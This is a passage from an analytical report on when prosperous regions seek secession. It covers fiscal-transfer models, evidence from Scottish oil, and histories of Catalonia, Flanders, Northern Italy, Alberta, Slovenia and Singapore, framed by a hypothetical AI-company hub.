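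Desmet and his co-authors chose 0.182 for β and 0.198 for δ, the values that best fit the stability of today's borders. With these values, if everyone in a country speaks the same language, residents of a region with a tenth of the population have a reason to leave only when their income is more than about 2.9 times that of the rest of the country. If the region has its own language, the threshold falls to about 0.8 times, so even a somewhat poorer region would want to leave. In the researchers' simulations for 3,003 regions, identity also matters far more than income.

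The formula probably understates how much money matters. It treats all public spending as a shared good like defence, which a seceding region has to buy again for itself. But much real spending goes on pensions and health care, which cost more when they cover more people, so a rich region that leaves no longer pays for other regions' pensioners and patients. The three-region example goes to the opposite extreme by treating all spending like pensions and health care, and it includes any savings from size in the 12%.

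### Insurance against bad years

Income from AI is volatile, and a region that is rich now may need help later. Suppose AI companies crash and the richest region's income per head falls from 300 to 60, while the others still earn 100 and 50. The national average is then 70. At a 30% tax rate, the region pays 18 per head and receives 21.

Perez-Sebastian and Raveh (2015), in *Natural Resources, Decentralization, and Risk Sharing*, argue that this kind of risk can make a booming region want closer union. In their model, a region with oil or minerals must decide, before it knows the price, whether to attempt secession. Leaving would divide the windfall among fewer people but make the region's budget depend more heavily on that price. If the price is volatile enough compared with its average, the region will accept less control over its own revenue after a boom. The calculation can change quickly,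 as it did in Scotland. Oil cost more than $100 a barrel shortly before the 2014 independence referendum, and by early 2015 the price had fallen by more than half.

In the three-region example, the union gives the hub rather poor insurance. Not counting the 12% cost of leaving, residents of an independent hub would have 300 in a good year and 60 in a bad one, compared with 255 and 63 in the union. With good and bad years equally likely, giving up 45 in a good year to gain 3 in a bad one is worthwhile only if extra income matters about 15 times as much in the bad year.

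Volatility helps keep the hub in the union mainly by lowering its average payment. With equal numbers of good and bad years, the hub's net contribution averages 21, or 11.7% of its average income of 180, just below the 12% it would lose by leaving.

The hub gains a motive to leave once it expects its lead to last. If it expects one bad year in ten, its average contribution is 14.6% of its income. The motive disappears only if it expects at least 47% of years to be bad. When everyone knows which region will usually be rich, a scheme that began as insurance mostly redistributes income. For this reason, Persson and Tabellini's *Federal Fiscal Constitutions* studies risk sharing and redistribution together.

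A hub could also insure itself by saving. The 45 that an independent hub kept in one good year would replace the union's payment of 3 in each of 15 bad years. Perez-Sebastian and Raveh leave out saving because governments in their model must balance their budgets in a single period. They expect that allowing governments to borrow would not change their main results, but saving clearly matters to a hub with such good years. But a hub can save only if it has a surplus. Scotland's government planned to put oil money into a fund like Norway's, but the economist Gavin McCrone calculated that the revenue would not even cover Scotland's existing deficit.

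Insurance through the national budget also fails when every region suffers at once. If a crash cut each of the three regions' incomes by 80%, the hub would still pay in 15% of its income. A national government can still help by borrowing, as the United States did during the pandemic, but a new state might have to borrow on worse terms.

### How partial compensation can prevent secession

Le Breton and Weber (2003), in *The Art of Making Everybody Happy*, also place citizens on a line and let the government charge people different amounts. The advantaged regions in their model are those closest to the government, in either location or preferences. The disadvantaged regions are those near the ends of the line, where the government suits people least. Income plays no part in the model, so "advantaged" does not mean rich.

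Suppose the government costs 12.5 per head, the lowest cost at which one country is still worth keeping together. The 40% of people nearest one end might consider leaving, and so might the 75% nearest the middle. The table shows the average burden per person, counting both tax and distance from the government.

| Compensation for distance | End group stays | End group leaves | Middle group stays | Middle group leaves |
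|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 41.3 | 31.3 | 35.4 |
| Half | 40.0 | 41.3 | 34.4 | 35.4 |
| Full | 37.5 | 41.3 | 37.5 | 35.4 |

When everyone pays the same tax, the end group does better by leaving. When taxes compensate people fully for their distance, the middle group bears the cost and does better by leaving. With half compensation, people at the ends pay nothing, those in the middle pay 25, and both groups stay. Le Breton and Weber proved that no other group would gain by leaving either.

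When the government costs 12.5 per head, 50% is the only compensation rate that keeps the country together. At higher costs, a wider range of rates works. Above 25 per head, a separate government is so expensive that any rate from none to full compensation prevents a split. The 50% rule also assumes that people are evenly spread along the line.

Le Breton and Weber also show that in their model no region can receive more than it pays in, because the other regions would then gain by leaving without it. Real countries keep poor regions that are net recipients year after year, so they must have reasons for staying together that the model leaves out, such as loyalty to the country or the value of a larger market.

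In the model, a hub whose residents want policies that the rest of the country rejects counts as disadvantaged and would pay less, however rich it is. A rich hub whose residents are content with national policy would pay more. The 50% compensates people for a government that suits them badly, so it does not mean that a country should close half the income gap between its regions.

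## Do richer regions have stronger secession movements?

Catalonia, Flanders and Lombardy are richer than the countries they belong to, and each has had a strong separatist party. Hamburg and the Paris region are also rich, but neither has one. Quebec has voted twice on independence even though its income is below the Canadian average. Examples of rich separatist regions are therefore weak evidence that richer regions have stronger secession movements, and researchers also have to look at rich regions without such movements and poorer regions with them.

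Most of these comparisons suggest that wealth strengthens secession movements where people already see themselves as different from the rest of the country, and has little effect elsewhere. Researchers disagree more about how large the effect is.

### Comparisons across many regions

Milanovic and Sambanis (2014), in *Explaining regional autonomy differences in decentralized countries*, reasoned that a region usually loses some income when it gains autonomy, and that a rich region can better afford the loss. As they expected, their data on regions in 48 countries showed that regions with higher incomes relative to the rest of the country tended to have more autonomy.

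But Milanovic and Sambanis measured the powers that regions actually had, not what residents wanted, as an earlier version of their paper, *Explaining the Demand for Sovereignty*, makes clear. Those powers depend on what the central government will grant as well as on what the region asks for. Ethnically distinct regions had less power than others, after the two researchers allowed for inequality among each region's residents. Governments may be reluctant to give powers to the groups most likely to use them to leave. The link with income could also run the other way, because controlling its own taxes and laws might make a region richer.

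Election results are closer to what residents want, and Desmet and colleagues summarize two studies of them. In *Regionalists against Secession* (2008), Jason Sorens found that secessionist parties in advanced democracies did better in richer regions. Regional parties that did not seek secession did better where people wanted cultural autonomy. In *Waving Goodbye?* (2018), Álvarez Pereira, Portos and Vourdas found that richer regions of Western Europe gave more support to autonomy and secession only if they were also culturally distinct.

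Comparing one region with another mixes the effect of wealth with everything else that differs between them. The economists Gehring and Schneider (2019) reduced this problem in *Regional Resources and Democratic Secessionism* by following many regions over time. When a region's wealth rose by 10% relative to the rest of its country, the vote share of secessionist parties rose by about 3 percentage points, according to *Separatism on the rise*, their own summary on VoxEU. The effect depends on relative wealth, so a boom that raised incomes equally everywhere would not produce it.

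Even this correlation may not show that wealth caused the votes, because something else may have changed at the same time. Flemish separatist parties gained votes as Antwerp's port grew and industry in French-speaking Wallonia declined, but Belgium was also becoming a federal state during those decades.

### Scottish oil

Gehring and Schneider studied British oil discoveries because they wanted a change in wealth that politics could not have caused. Oil companies made their first large discoveries in the North Sea around 1970, which surprised both voters and parties. Almost all the British oil lay in waters that an independent Scotland would probably control. Wales, which also had a nationalist party dating from the early 20th century, had no comparable discovery.

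In the 1970 general election, before the discoveries, the Scottish National Party (SNP) won 11.4% of the vote in Scotland and Plaid Cymru won 11.5% in Wales. In October 1974 the SNP won 30.4% and Plaid Cymru 10.8%. If the SNP's share would otherwise have changed as Plaid Cymru's did, something that affected only Scotland added nearly 20 points to it.

To find out how much of this was due to oil, Gehring and Schneider used the dates of individual discoveries, which nobody could predict exactly. They estimated that each giant field (more than 500 million barrels) added about 2 points to the SNP's vote. The effect was larger when the world oil price was high, and Britain produced too little oil to influence that price much. They attributed 12 to 16 points of the SNP's vote to oil, or about two thirds of its gains in the 1970s.

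The oil had not yet made Scots richer when they voted this way, because production did not start until 1975. But the discoveries changed what they could expect from independence. People who liked the idea of a Scottish state but doubted that it could support itself financially now had a reason to vote for one, and the SNP campaigned on the slogan "It's Scotland's oil".

With only two regions, however, it is hard to separate the effect of oil from that of other events at the time. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, which made the North Sea fields more valuable but also pushed Britain into recession. Many voters turned against both main parties. This helped the Liberals in Wales, where they more than doubled their vote share between 1970 and February 1974, but in Scotland they gained only a few points. The SNP may have received protest votes that went to the Liberals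 elsewhere. Gehring and Schneider controlled for other events in several ways, so oil very probably helped the SNP, but the estimate of two thirds is less certain.

Oil also explains the SNP's rise better than its later results. Government revenue from the North Sea peaked in the mid-1980s, yet the party won only 11.8% of the Scottish vote in 1983. In 2015 it won 50%, a few months after the oil price halved. Gehring and Schneider concluded that highly visible events such as discoveries affect opinion more than revenue does. A secessionist party may therefore gain from a boom before the money arrives, even if independence would not make the region better off.

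### A simulation of regions around the world

Desmet and colleagues found that differences in identity affected simulated support for secession much more than differences in income, which seems to conflict with the Scottish result. They used the formula for income and identity from the previous section to estimate how many people in each region would prefer independence. The published version of their study covers 3,153 regions in 177 countries. They estimated that, on average, 10.1% of a region's people would prefer to secede. Support fell to 0.2% when they removed differences in identity from the simulation, while removing differences in income had no major effect.

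The 2022 version of the study, which covered 3,003 regions, shows why income seemed to matter so little. Average support for secession was 7.5%, and giving every region its country's average income raised it by 0.9 points, because increases in some regions largely cancelled out decreases in others. Support fell in rich regions such as South Africa's Western Cape, but rose in poorer regions with their own identity, such as Quebec and the Eastern Cape, because staying would no longer give them a share of a richer country's tax base. When Desmet and colleagues looked only at regions with some support for secession, equalizing incomes reduced that support from 44% to 38%.

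They also calculated how much poorer a region would have to become before its people gave up on secession. Among regions where at least 10% of people wanted independence, income had to fall by an average of 43% before support dropped below 1%. The figure varied widely:

| Region | Fall in income needed |
|---|---|
| Catalonia | 5% |
| Western Cape | 20% |
| Tibet | 30% |
| Lombardy | 35% |
| Sardinia | 40% |

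To test the simulation, the researchers compiled a list of 2,529 active secessionist organizations from Wikipedia and matched them to regions. About 17% of regions had at least one. Regions where the simulation predicted at least 10% support for secession were 12 percentage points more likely to have such an organization than other regions in the same country. But the simulation also makes mistakes, such as putting Germany's Saarland among the tenth of regions with the most support, although no sizable party campaigns for independence there.

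### Weaknesses of the simulation

Desmet and his co-authors chose values for the importance of income and identity that came closest to leaving today's borders unchanged, with as few regions as possible wanting to leave and as few neighbouring countries as possible wanting to merge. They did not estimate these values from surveys or votes. Their method assumes that regions stay in their countries because their people prefer it. But some stay because the law or the army would stop them from leaving, as in Tibet. If many regions are like this, the simulation understates how many people want to leave.

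Another method, using data on defence spending and on votes for regional parties in a few rich democracies, gave similar results. Equalizing incomes changed average support only from 6.4% to 6.3%, while removing identity differences cut it to 0.5%. But both methods rely on the same formula, which treats all public spending as a shared good and so probably understates the importance of money.

The income data also understate how much richer some places are than their surroundings. They date from 2000 and use a grid of squares about 110 kilometres from north to south. The researchers divided each square's GDP equally among its residents, so a rich city appears no richer per person than the towns in the same square. This matters little for a large region such as Bavaria, but it could hide much of the lead of a small and very prosperous one, such as a company hub.

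Another simplification is that everyone in a region has the same income. People in the same region who speak the same language therefore all want the same thing, and support for secession changes in sudden jumps. The effect is visible in a test on the Soviet Union, where the researchers used data from around 1990 to estimate how many people in each republic would have preferred independence:

| Republic | Using wages | Using GDP | Using wages, with other parameter values |
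|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Armenia | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| Ukraine | 77% | 66% | 2% |
| Uzbekistan | 2% | 0% | 81% |
| Belarus | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Some of these results fit what happened. Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Georgia, the first to declare independence, have majorities for it in every version. Belarus and Kazakhstan, among the last to leave, never have one. But Armenia goes from almost unanimous support to none when GDP replaces wages as the measure of income. Armenia's language and identity are the same in both columns, so income decided the result in this case.

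Ukraine's result depends on how the researchers classify languages. They used a family tree of languages with 15 levels, from broad families down to close relatives such as Picard and French. Their main version uses the most detailed level, where Ukrainian and Russian are different languages. The other version uses a coarser level that groups them together, and predicted support for independence in Ukraine falls to 2%. More than 90% of Ukrainian voters actually chose independence in December 1991.

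Language is also an incomplete measure of identity. Almost everyone in Scotland speaks English, and Scottish identity owes more to the country's history as a separate kingdom, with its own courts and church, than to a language. Desmet and his co-authors acknowledge that religion and ethnicity matter too, but say no good data on them exist for regions worldwide. A better measure could make identity look even more important.

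### How both results can be true

Oil helped the SNP because Scotland already had a national identity and a party that wanted independence. Gehring and Schneider found that changes in wealth affect support for secession only where cultural differences or past repression have already created some support. They also note that a region at the centre of power, such as England in the United Kingdom, has little reason to leave. In Desmet's simulation, identity usually determines whether a region comes close to wanting to leave, and income can then decide whether it does. Catalonia is so close to that point in the simulation that a 5% fall in income would end its support for secession.

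The two studies' estimates are also closer than their conclusions suggest. In the 2022 simulation, regions with at least 10% support for secession were on average 13% richer than their countries, so bringing them down to the average would cut their income by about 11.5%. At Gehring and Schneider's rate of 3 points for every 10%, secessionist parties would lose about 3.5 points. The simulation gave a loss of 6 points for regions with some support, so the estimated effect of income is somewhat larger in the simulation than in the election results. The comparison is rough because the groups of regions are not identical and voting for a secessionist party is not the same as wanting independence.

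In the simulation, identity matters much more than income partly because the researchers made a much larger change to it, giving a whole country one identity but removing only a 13% lead in income. An AI boom could create much larger income gaps. As the previous section showed, under the same formula a region with no language of its own has a reason to leave once its income is about 2.9 times that of the rest of the country. Few regions in the 2000 data were anywhere near that point, so the finding that income matters little has not really been tested at income gaps that large.

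Even wealth and identity together may not produce a separatist movement. In 19th-century Belgium, French-speaking Wallonia was richer than Flanders and paid transfers to it, but had no such movement. Vanschoonbeek (2020) argues in *Divided We Stand* that the state was too small for the payments to matter. Only wealthier men could vote, and they kept taxes low. Separatism appeared after poorer people gained the vote and the welfare state grew. His model of Belgium, based on this idea, matched the timing of the main political changes but not always the region where they occurred. If he is right, the same income gap causes more conflict in a country with a large national budget.

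### Which findings depend on resources that cannot move

The strongest evidence that wealth causes secessionism comes from oil. In *No Extraction without Representation*, Hunziker and Cederman (2017) found that oil production makes armed secessionist conflict more likely, particularly where ethnic minorities live. Comparing regions with and without oil production can mislead, because companies may avoid drilling where they expect fighting. The researchers therefore used the location of sedimentary basins, the geological formations where oil occurs. These basins formed millions of years before any modern dispute, so a link between them and conflict is more likely to reflect the effect of oil itself.

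Morelli and Rohner (2015) found in *Resource Concentration and Civil Wars* that civil war is more likely when natural resources and ethnic groups are both concentrated in particular areas. A group living apart from the others on land with most of the country's oil has more to gain by fighting for that land than a group spread across the country.

These findings may have little relevance to AI companies, because a region that secedes would keep its oil but might lose its researchers and founders. North Sea oil also belonged to the state, so every Scot could hope to benefit from a Scottish government's share of it. An AI company belongs to its investors and staff, and their neighbours benefit only through taxes, local spending and higher property prices.

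Compute hubs are somewhat more like oil regions, especially if they have chip plants, which are harder to move than servers. A newly independent government could tax the buildings and equipment but could not be sure of attracting the next round of investment.

Gehring and Schneider's figure of 3 points for a 10% rise in wealth is the most likely to apply to a company hub, because they measured wealth by GDP per person, whatever its source. They count skilled workers and good institutions among a region's resources, along with oil, ports and beaches. But their figure is an average across regions with very different sources of income, so it does not show whether votes respond as strongly when the wealth can move elsewhere.

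A boom in a company hub also attracts far more workers from elsewhere than an offshore oil field does. Desmet and his co-authors found that diversity within regions holds back secession. They found that average support for secession would rise from 7.5% to 20% if people stopped caring about language differences inside their own region after independence. A hub that recruits from the whole country and abroad becomes more mixed as it grows richer, so the boom that increases its net contribution may also make its residents less likely to see themselves as a separate people.

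## What happened when prosperous regions fought over their transfers?

Western European governments greatly expanded pensions, health care and benefits after 1945, and taxes from richer regions began to pay for services in poorer ones on a larger scale than ever before. For about thirty years, few people in the richer regions objected. Separatist parties in Catalonia, Flanders and northern Italy made these transfers their main complaint only after the mid-1970s, when growth slowed and budgets tightened.

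In *The Nationalism of the Rich* (2020), the historian Emmanuel Dalle Mulle links the change to economic growth. While incomes rose quickly, so did tax revenue, and governments could pay for new benefits without raising tax rates. A region whose income grows by 5% in a year can pay an extra 1% of its income to the rest of the country and still end the year better off. If its income stops growing, the same extra payment makes its residents poorer.

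Dalle Mulle uses "nationalism of the rich" to describe separatism whose leaders claim that poorer regions, or a wasteful state, exploit their prosperous region. These leaders argue that their region cannot choose to stop paying, that national parties hide the payments and use them to buy votes, and that the money keeps the recipients dependent. They also complain that donor regions end up with worse services than recipient regions. Italy's Northern League and the Flemish parties openly accused people in poorer regions of living on welfare, while the Catalan Republican Left (ERC) blamed the Spanish state instead.

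Growth slowed across Western Europe, but most rich regions did not turn to separatism. Many of those with net contributions as large as Catalonia's or Flanders' contain the national capital, so they have little reason to leave. The German state of Bavaria is harder to explain. It has a strong regional identity, it rose from below-average income in the 1950s to become a large net contributor, and it has gone to court over its payments, yet no comparable separatist movement appeared there.

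Dalle Mulle attributes this partly to Germany's careful budgeting. In 1990, Belgium and Italy had two of the three highest public debts among advanced economies, while Germany's was 43.6% of GDP. But Spain's was 42.5%, so the level of debt cannot explain why Catalonia differed from Bavaria. The speed at which Spain's public finances changed might explain it. Spain's debt had tripled in twelve years, and its tax revenue grew faster relative to GDP in the 1980s than in any other Western economy.

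### Catalonia

Catalan nationalists bargained for money in the first decades of Spanish democracy. Both main Spanish parties sometimes needed their votes in the national parliament, and in return the regions got a larger share of the income tax their residents paid. The share was 15% from 1994, 30% from 1997 and 50% after a 2009 reform.

Catalonia also negotiated a new Statute of Autonomy, the law that sets out its powers, and Catalan voters approved it in 2006. The conservative People's Party (PP) challenged the statute in Spain's Constitutional Court, which in June 2010 struck down all or part of 14 articles and narrowed the meaning of 27 others. The statute had made Catalonia's payments to poorer regions conditional on those regions taxing themselves about as heavily as Catalonia did, and the court removed the condition. It also held that the statute's promise of national investment in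 line with Catalonia's share of the economy did not bind the Spanish parliament.

Hundreds of thousands of people marched in Barcelona after the ruling. But in surveys by the Catalan government's polling institute, support for an independent state rose only from about 22% shortly before the ruling to 25% at the end of 2010, before reaching 34% in June 2012 and 44% that November. By then Spain was in a deep recession, and a quarter of its workers were unemployed. The Catalan government had cut spending on hospitals and schools, and in August 2012 it asked a national rescue fund for €5 billion. Its leaders replied to critics that Catalan taxpayers had supplied the money.

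In September 2012 the Catalan president, Artur Mas, asked for a fiscal pact under which Catalonia would collect its own taxes and pay the national government an agreed sum, much as the Basque Country does. The prime minister, Mariano Rajoy of the PP, refused, saying the constitution did not allow it. He was also trying to close a large budget deficit, and his party had a majority, so he did not need Catalan votes. Mas called an early election and promised a vote on Catalonia's future.

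The Spanish government refused to permit such a vote, but the Catalan government held one anyway on 1 October 2017. The Constitutional Court had suspended it, and police tried to stop people voting. About 90% of those who took part chose independence, but turnout was only 43%, because most opponents stayed at home. The Catalan parliament declared independence on 27 October, and Rajoy dismissed the Catalan government the same day. No country recognized the declaration. Spain's Supreme Court later jailed nine leaders of the movement, whom the next government pardoned in 2021. More than 3,000 companies, including Catalonia's two largest banks, moved their registered offices out of the region, although most kept their staff there.

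After 2017 the Catalan independence movement went back to bargaining. In 2024 ERC helped Salvador Illa, a Socialist who opposes independence, become president of Catalonia in return for a new financing system. According to Catalan News' *Spain's finance minister vows to resubmit regional funding model* (2026), the system would have raised the regions' share of income tax from 50% to 55% and of value-added tax from 50% to 56.5%. Each year it would have given Catalonia an extra €4.7 billion and all the regions together an extra €21 billion. ERC's leader said the deal respected "ordinality", as Meseguer Mañá reported in *Junqueras diu que l'acord de finançament respecta l'ordinalitat* (2026). Under this principle, a region that ranks third in what it can raise per head should not fall below third after equalization.

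The deal would have reduced Catalonia's net contribution by much less than €4.7 billion, because the national government would have had to replace the €21 billion it gave up, partly with money from Catalans. Catalonia has about 19% of Spain's economy, so if taxpayers in each region had covered the cost in proportion to the size of its economy, Catalans would have paid about €4.0 billion, leaving a net gain of about €0.7 billion. The deal would mainly have shifted money from the national government to every regional government.

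Most regions opposed the plan, but the council of national and regional governments endorsed it in September 2026. Serra noted in *El nou finançament s'aprova avui malgrat el "no" de la majoria* (2026) that it didn't give Catalonia control of tax collection. The plan lacked the votes to pass in the Spanish parliament, and Junts, the separatist party that grew out of Mas's, demanded a Basque-style arrangement instead. The plan lapsed when Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called an early election.

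The PP and Vox, a party further to the right, won a majority in that election on 29 November, according to Catalan News' *Spain shifts right* (2026). The Catalan parties' agreements with Sánchez's government have therefore ended, according to Serra Carné's *La mayoría de las derechas desfigura la legislatura catalana* (2026). ERC, which had negotiated the deal, won 11 seats, up from seven in 2023, while Junts fell from seven to five. Support for independence had grown by September but was still far from 50%, according to Tugas Vilardell's *El col·lapse del procés no enfonsa el suport a la independència* (2026), while many more Catalans wanted greater self-government.

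Since the 1990s, Spanish governments have offered Catalonia more money mainly when they needed its parties' votes. They needed those votes in 1993, 1996 and 2024, but not in 2012, and the next government will not need them either.

### Flanders

As Wallonia's coal and steel industries declined in the 1960s and 1970s, Dutch-speaking Flanders became the richer region, and the Flemish became net contributors just as Walloon unemployment was rising. The Flemish movement was much older. For most of Belgium's history it had demanded equal treatment for the Dutch language, and it began complaining about money later.

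Belgium's national parties repeatedly gave both sides more autonomy. The country has reformed its constitution six times since 1970:

| Reform | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Recognized language communities and regions |
| 1980 | Gave Flanders and Wallonia their own governments |
| 1988–89 | Created a Brussels region and handed education to the language communities |
| 1993 | Made Belgium formally a federal state |
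| 2001 | Gave the regions more power over taxes |
| 2011–14 | Handed over child benefit, parts of health care and about a quarter of income tax |

The reforms left most of the transfers in place, because the national government still ran pensions, health insurance and unemployment benefits. The New Flemish Alliance (N-VA), founded in 2001, campaigned against the transfers. In 2005 its leader, Bart De Wever, drove trucks full of fake banknotes to Wallonia to show voters how much the party thought Flanders was paying. The N-VA won more votes than any other Belgian party in both 2010 and 2014, according to openDemocracy's *At the roots of the nationalism of the rich*. After the 2010 election, the parties took 541 days to form a government.

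The sixth reform, which grew out of those talks, included a payment to protect regions that would lose money, mainly Wallonia. The payment stayed fixed for ten years and is now falling to zero over another ten. This gave Wallonia time to adjust and Flanders a date on which this particular transfer would end.

De Wever became Belgium's prime minister in February 2025, although his party's official aim is still an independent Flanders. His coalition has limited unemployment benefits to about two years. The rule applies nationwide but saves the most money in Wallonia and Brussels, where long-term unemployment is higher, so he has reduced transfers without changing the constitution.

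N-VA and the more radical Vlaams Belang together won about 46% of the vote for the Flemish parliament in 2024. Surveys find much lower support for independence itself. Many of the parties' voters seem to want lower transfers, more autonomy or less immigration, and they have got some of this under Belgium's system.

### Northern Italy

Umberto Bossi formed the Northern League around 1990 by uniting regional parties from Lombardy, Veneto and other parts of the north. These parties were strongest in areas of small firms that had recently caught up with the old industrial cities. Their voters complained that northern taxes paid for waste in Rome and in the poorer south. Corruption trials that destroyed Italy's governing parties in the early 1990s made the complaint more convincing.

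The League won 10% of the national vote in 1996 and then declared the independence of "Padania", its name for the north. Few northerners had ever considered themselves Padanians. Venice and Milan had belonged to different states for centuries, and most people in both thought of themselves as Italian. The national government largely ignored the declaration. By the European election of 1999 the League's vote had fallen to 4.5%.

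Bossi gave up secession and joined Silvio Berlusconi's national coalition to seek more autonomy. In 2006 Italian voters rejected a constitutional reform that would have given the regions more power. A later leader, Matteo Salvini, dropped "Northern" from the party's name for the 2018 election and campaigned throughout Italy against immigration. The party won 17% of the vote, far more than it ever had as a northern party. It now needed southern votes, so it could hardly keep accusing southerners of living at the north's expense.

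Demand for autonomy continued in Lombardy and Veneto. In their 2017 referendums, at least 95% of those who voted in each region backed more autonomy, though turnout in Lombardy was only 38%. Veneto's president wanted the region to keep nine tenths of its taxes. In 2024 the national parliament, with the League in the governing majority, passed a law that let regions negotiate control over up to 23 policy areas, including health and education.

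The law did not let regions keep nine tenths of their taxes, and the Constitutional Court weakened it within months. The court ruled that a region may take over particular functions but not whole policy areas, and that parliament must guide ministers when they decide which services every region has to guarantee. In November 2025 the government signed preliminary agreements with four northern regions. Thirty years after Bossi's declaration, the north's net contribution remains largely intact.

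### Alberta

Alberta's quarrel with the Canadian government began with oil prices. In 1980, after world prices soared, the federal government introduced the National Energy Program, which kept the domestic price of oil below the world price and gave Ottawa more of the revenue. Albertans in effect subsidized oil for consumers elsewhere. A separatist won a provincial by-election in 1982 but lost the seat in that year's general election, and a new federal government began to dismantle the program in 1985. Separatist parties usually won only 1% or 2% of the vote after that, according to former premier Jason Kenney.

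The grievance later shifted to equalization payments, which Alberta has not received since the 1960s. In October 2021 Kenney, then premier, held a referendum on removing the commitment to equalization from Canada's constitution. About 62% voted to remove it, but Edmonton, the provincial capital, voted against, as CTV News reported in *Alberta barely rejects permanent daylight time; majority supports ending equalization*. Alberta cannot amend the constitution alone. The federal government did not open talks, and the payments continued.

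By 2026 Albertans were debating whether to leave Canada altogether. Anger over COVID-19 restrictions had brought activists into the separatist movement, and many Albertans blamed the federal government for holding back their oil industry. The premier, Danielle Smith, opposed independence but called a referendum under pressure from separatists in her own party, as the Associated Press reported in *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (ABC News, 2026).

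The ballot on 19 October offered two options: remain a province of Canada, or begin the legal process required to hold a binding vote on separation. The final count, given in Lavallee-Koenig's *Alberta referendum official results* (2026), was:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Remain a province | 1,556,316 | 74.9% |
| Begin the legal process | 520,233 | 25.1% |

Turnout was 70.4%, the highest in any provincewide vote since at least 1975, according to Farrell's *Final numbers in* (2026). Separatists did best in rural areas, taking 45.2% of the vote in Drayton Valley–Devon, west of Edmonton. In a partial count the next morning, they led in only one district, according to Cournoyer's *Albertans overwhelmingly vote to stay in Canada* (2026). Campaign polls had shown that about half of the governing party's voters sided with them.

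Not all of these voters wanted to leave. CTV News reported in *‘I will honour this mandate’* (2026) that Kenney put committed separatists at 6% to 8% of Albertans and said that others had wanted to send a message. If he is right, only a quarter to a third of those who chose the legal process wanted independence. But Kenney opposes the movement, and the vote cannot show how many wanted independence because people could use the question to protest with little risk.

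Smith has promised not to hold another referendum on separation while she is premier. She cited an energy agreement with the federal government and plans for a pipeline as evidence that Canada had listened. US President Donald Trump's tariffs and threats to annex Canada had also helped the federal side. Neither the vote nor the energy agreement changed equalization, which was no longer the main issue in the dispute.

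### Slovenia

Slovenia had about 8% of Yugoslavia's people but produced about a sixth of its output. Its output per head was more than seven times that of Kosovo, the poorest area. From 1965 the richer republics paid into a federal fund that made cheap loans to the poorer ones and to Kosovo. The levy was about 1.5% to 2% of a republic's output. High inflation later wiped out most of the value of the repayments, so the loans were close to gifts. Kosovo still fell further behind, partly because its population grew quickly.

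Slovenes objected more strongly in the 1980s, when Yugoslavia could not pay its foreign debts and living standards fell sharply. In 1989, prices rose more than twentyfold. Slovenian politicians argued that the fund paid for wasteful projects and that Slovenia should decide how to spend its own money. Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, wanted a stronger federal government. His allies took over the leadership of Kosovo, Vojvodina and Montenegro, giving him control of four of the eight votes in Yugoslavia's collective presidency.

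In December 1989, after Slovenia had banned a rally by Milošević's supporters, Serbia called for a boycott of Slovenian goods. Slovenia responded by cutting its payments to the federation. Slovenia and Croatia proposed turning Yugoslavia into a loose confederation of sovereign states, but Serbia rejected the idea. On 23 December 1990, 88% of Slovenia's eligible voters voted for independence. Slovenia declared it in June 1991, and the Yugoslav army withdrew after a ten-day war.

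The fund explains why Slovenes were receptive to independence, but avoiding its levy cannot have been worth the economic loss from leaving. Slovenia's output fell by about 9% in 1991 as it lost much of its Yugoslav market, and that drop was several times the annual levy. Slovenia had also cut its payments while still in the federation, so it did not need independence to escape them. Bosnia and Macedonia left too, although they had received money from the fund. By 1991, people in several republics feared living in a state that Milošević controlled, whether their republic paid into the fund or received money from it.

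### Singapore

Singapore joined Malaya, Sabah and Sarawak to form Malaysia in September 1963. It was the richest part of the new country, and it expected a common market to give its factories customers on the mainland. In return, the federal government would receive 40% of the national taxes collected in Singapore, and Singapore would lend money to Sabah and Sarawak, the poorer states on Borneo. Singapore kept control of education and labour policy but accepted only 15 of the 159 seats in the federal parliament.

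Each side soon complained that the other was breaking the bargain. The federal government was slow to create the common market, and Singapore held back the loan. In late 1964 the federal finance minister, Tan Siew Sin, introduced taxes that Singapore's leaders thought would hit its businesses hardest. He also proposed raising the federal share of Singapore's revenue from 40% to 60%, though the common market hardly existed.

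A quarrel over race was more dangerous. About three quarters of Singapore's people were Chinese, while the main federal party, UMNO, represented Malays and defended their special position in law. Singapore's governing party, led by Lee Kuan Yew, ran candidates on the mainland in 1964 and then campaigned for a Malaysia that treated every race equally. Riots between Malays and Chinese in Singapore killed 36 people in 1964. The prime minister, Tunku Abdul Rahman, concluded he had to remove Singapore from the federation to prevent worse violence. Singapore's finance minister, Goh Keng Swee, had decided the merger had failed, and he negotiated the terms of Singapore's exit. On 9 August 1965 the federal parliament approved the separation by 126 votes to none.

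The federal government had a financial reason to keep Singapore, because separation ended the 40% payment. It let Singapore go because its leaders feared further violence and the loss of political control. Money mattered more to Singapore. The common market had been its main economic reason to join, and without it Singapore got little in return for its payments. Even so, Lee wept on television when he announced the separation, since many people doubted that a city with high unemployment and no hinterland could survive alone.

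### Why some conflicts went further than others

| Region | Separate identity | Economy at the time | Centre's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | Strong | Collapse | Serbian boycott, then force | Independence |
| Singapore | Divided by race from the centre | High unemployment | Demand for more revenue, then expulsion | Independence |
| Catalonia | Strong | Deep recession | Refused the pact and a vote | Failed declaration |
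| Flanders | Strong | Slow growth, high debt | Repeated grants of autonomy | Federal state |
| Northern Italy | Weak | Budget and corruption crisis | Ignored the declaration | League dropped secession |
| Alberta | Moderate | US trade war | Allowed a vote, made an energy deal | 75% chose to remain |
| Bavaria | Fairly strong | Sound budgets | Argued in court | No large movement |

About 88% of all eligible voters chose independence in Slovenia in 1990 and 38% did in Catalonia in 2017, while 18% in Alberta voted to begin the legal process in 2026. The shares differ partly because the Catalan vote was illegal and the Albertan one was not a direct vote on independence.

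The size of the payments does not explain this order. Slovenia's levy was below 2% of its output, although it also paid toward the federal budget, while even the lowest official estimate of Catalonia's net contribution in 2022 was about 3% of its GDP. Separate identity fits the order better. The three regions that went furthest had populations that already differed from the rest of the country in language or ethnicity, whereas the Northern League had to invent a nation. But a strong identity was not enough to produce a vote on independence, since Flanders has as strong an identity as Catalonia and never held one.

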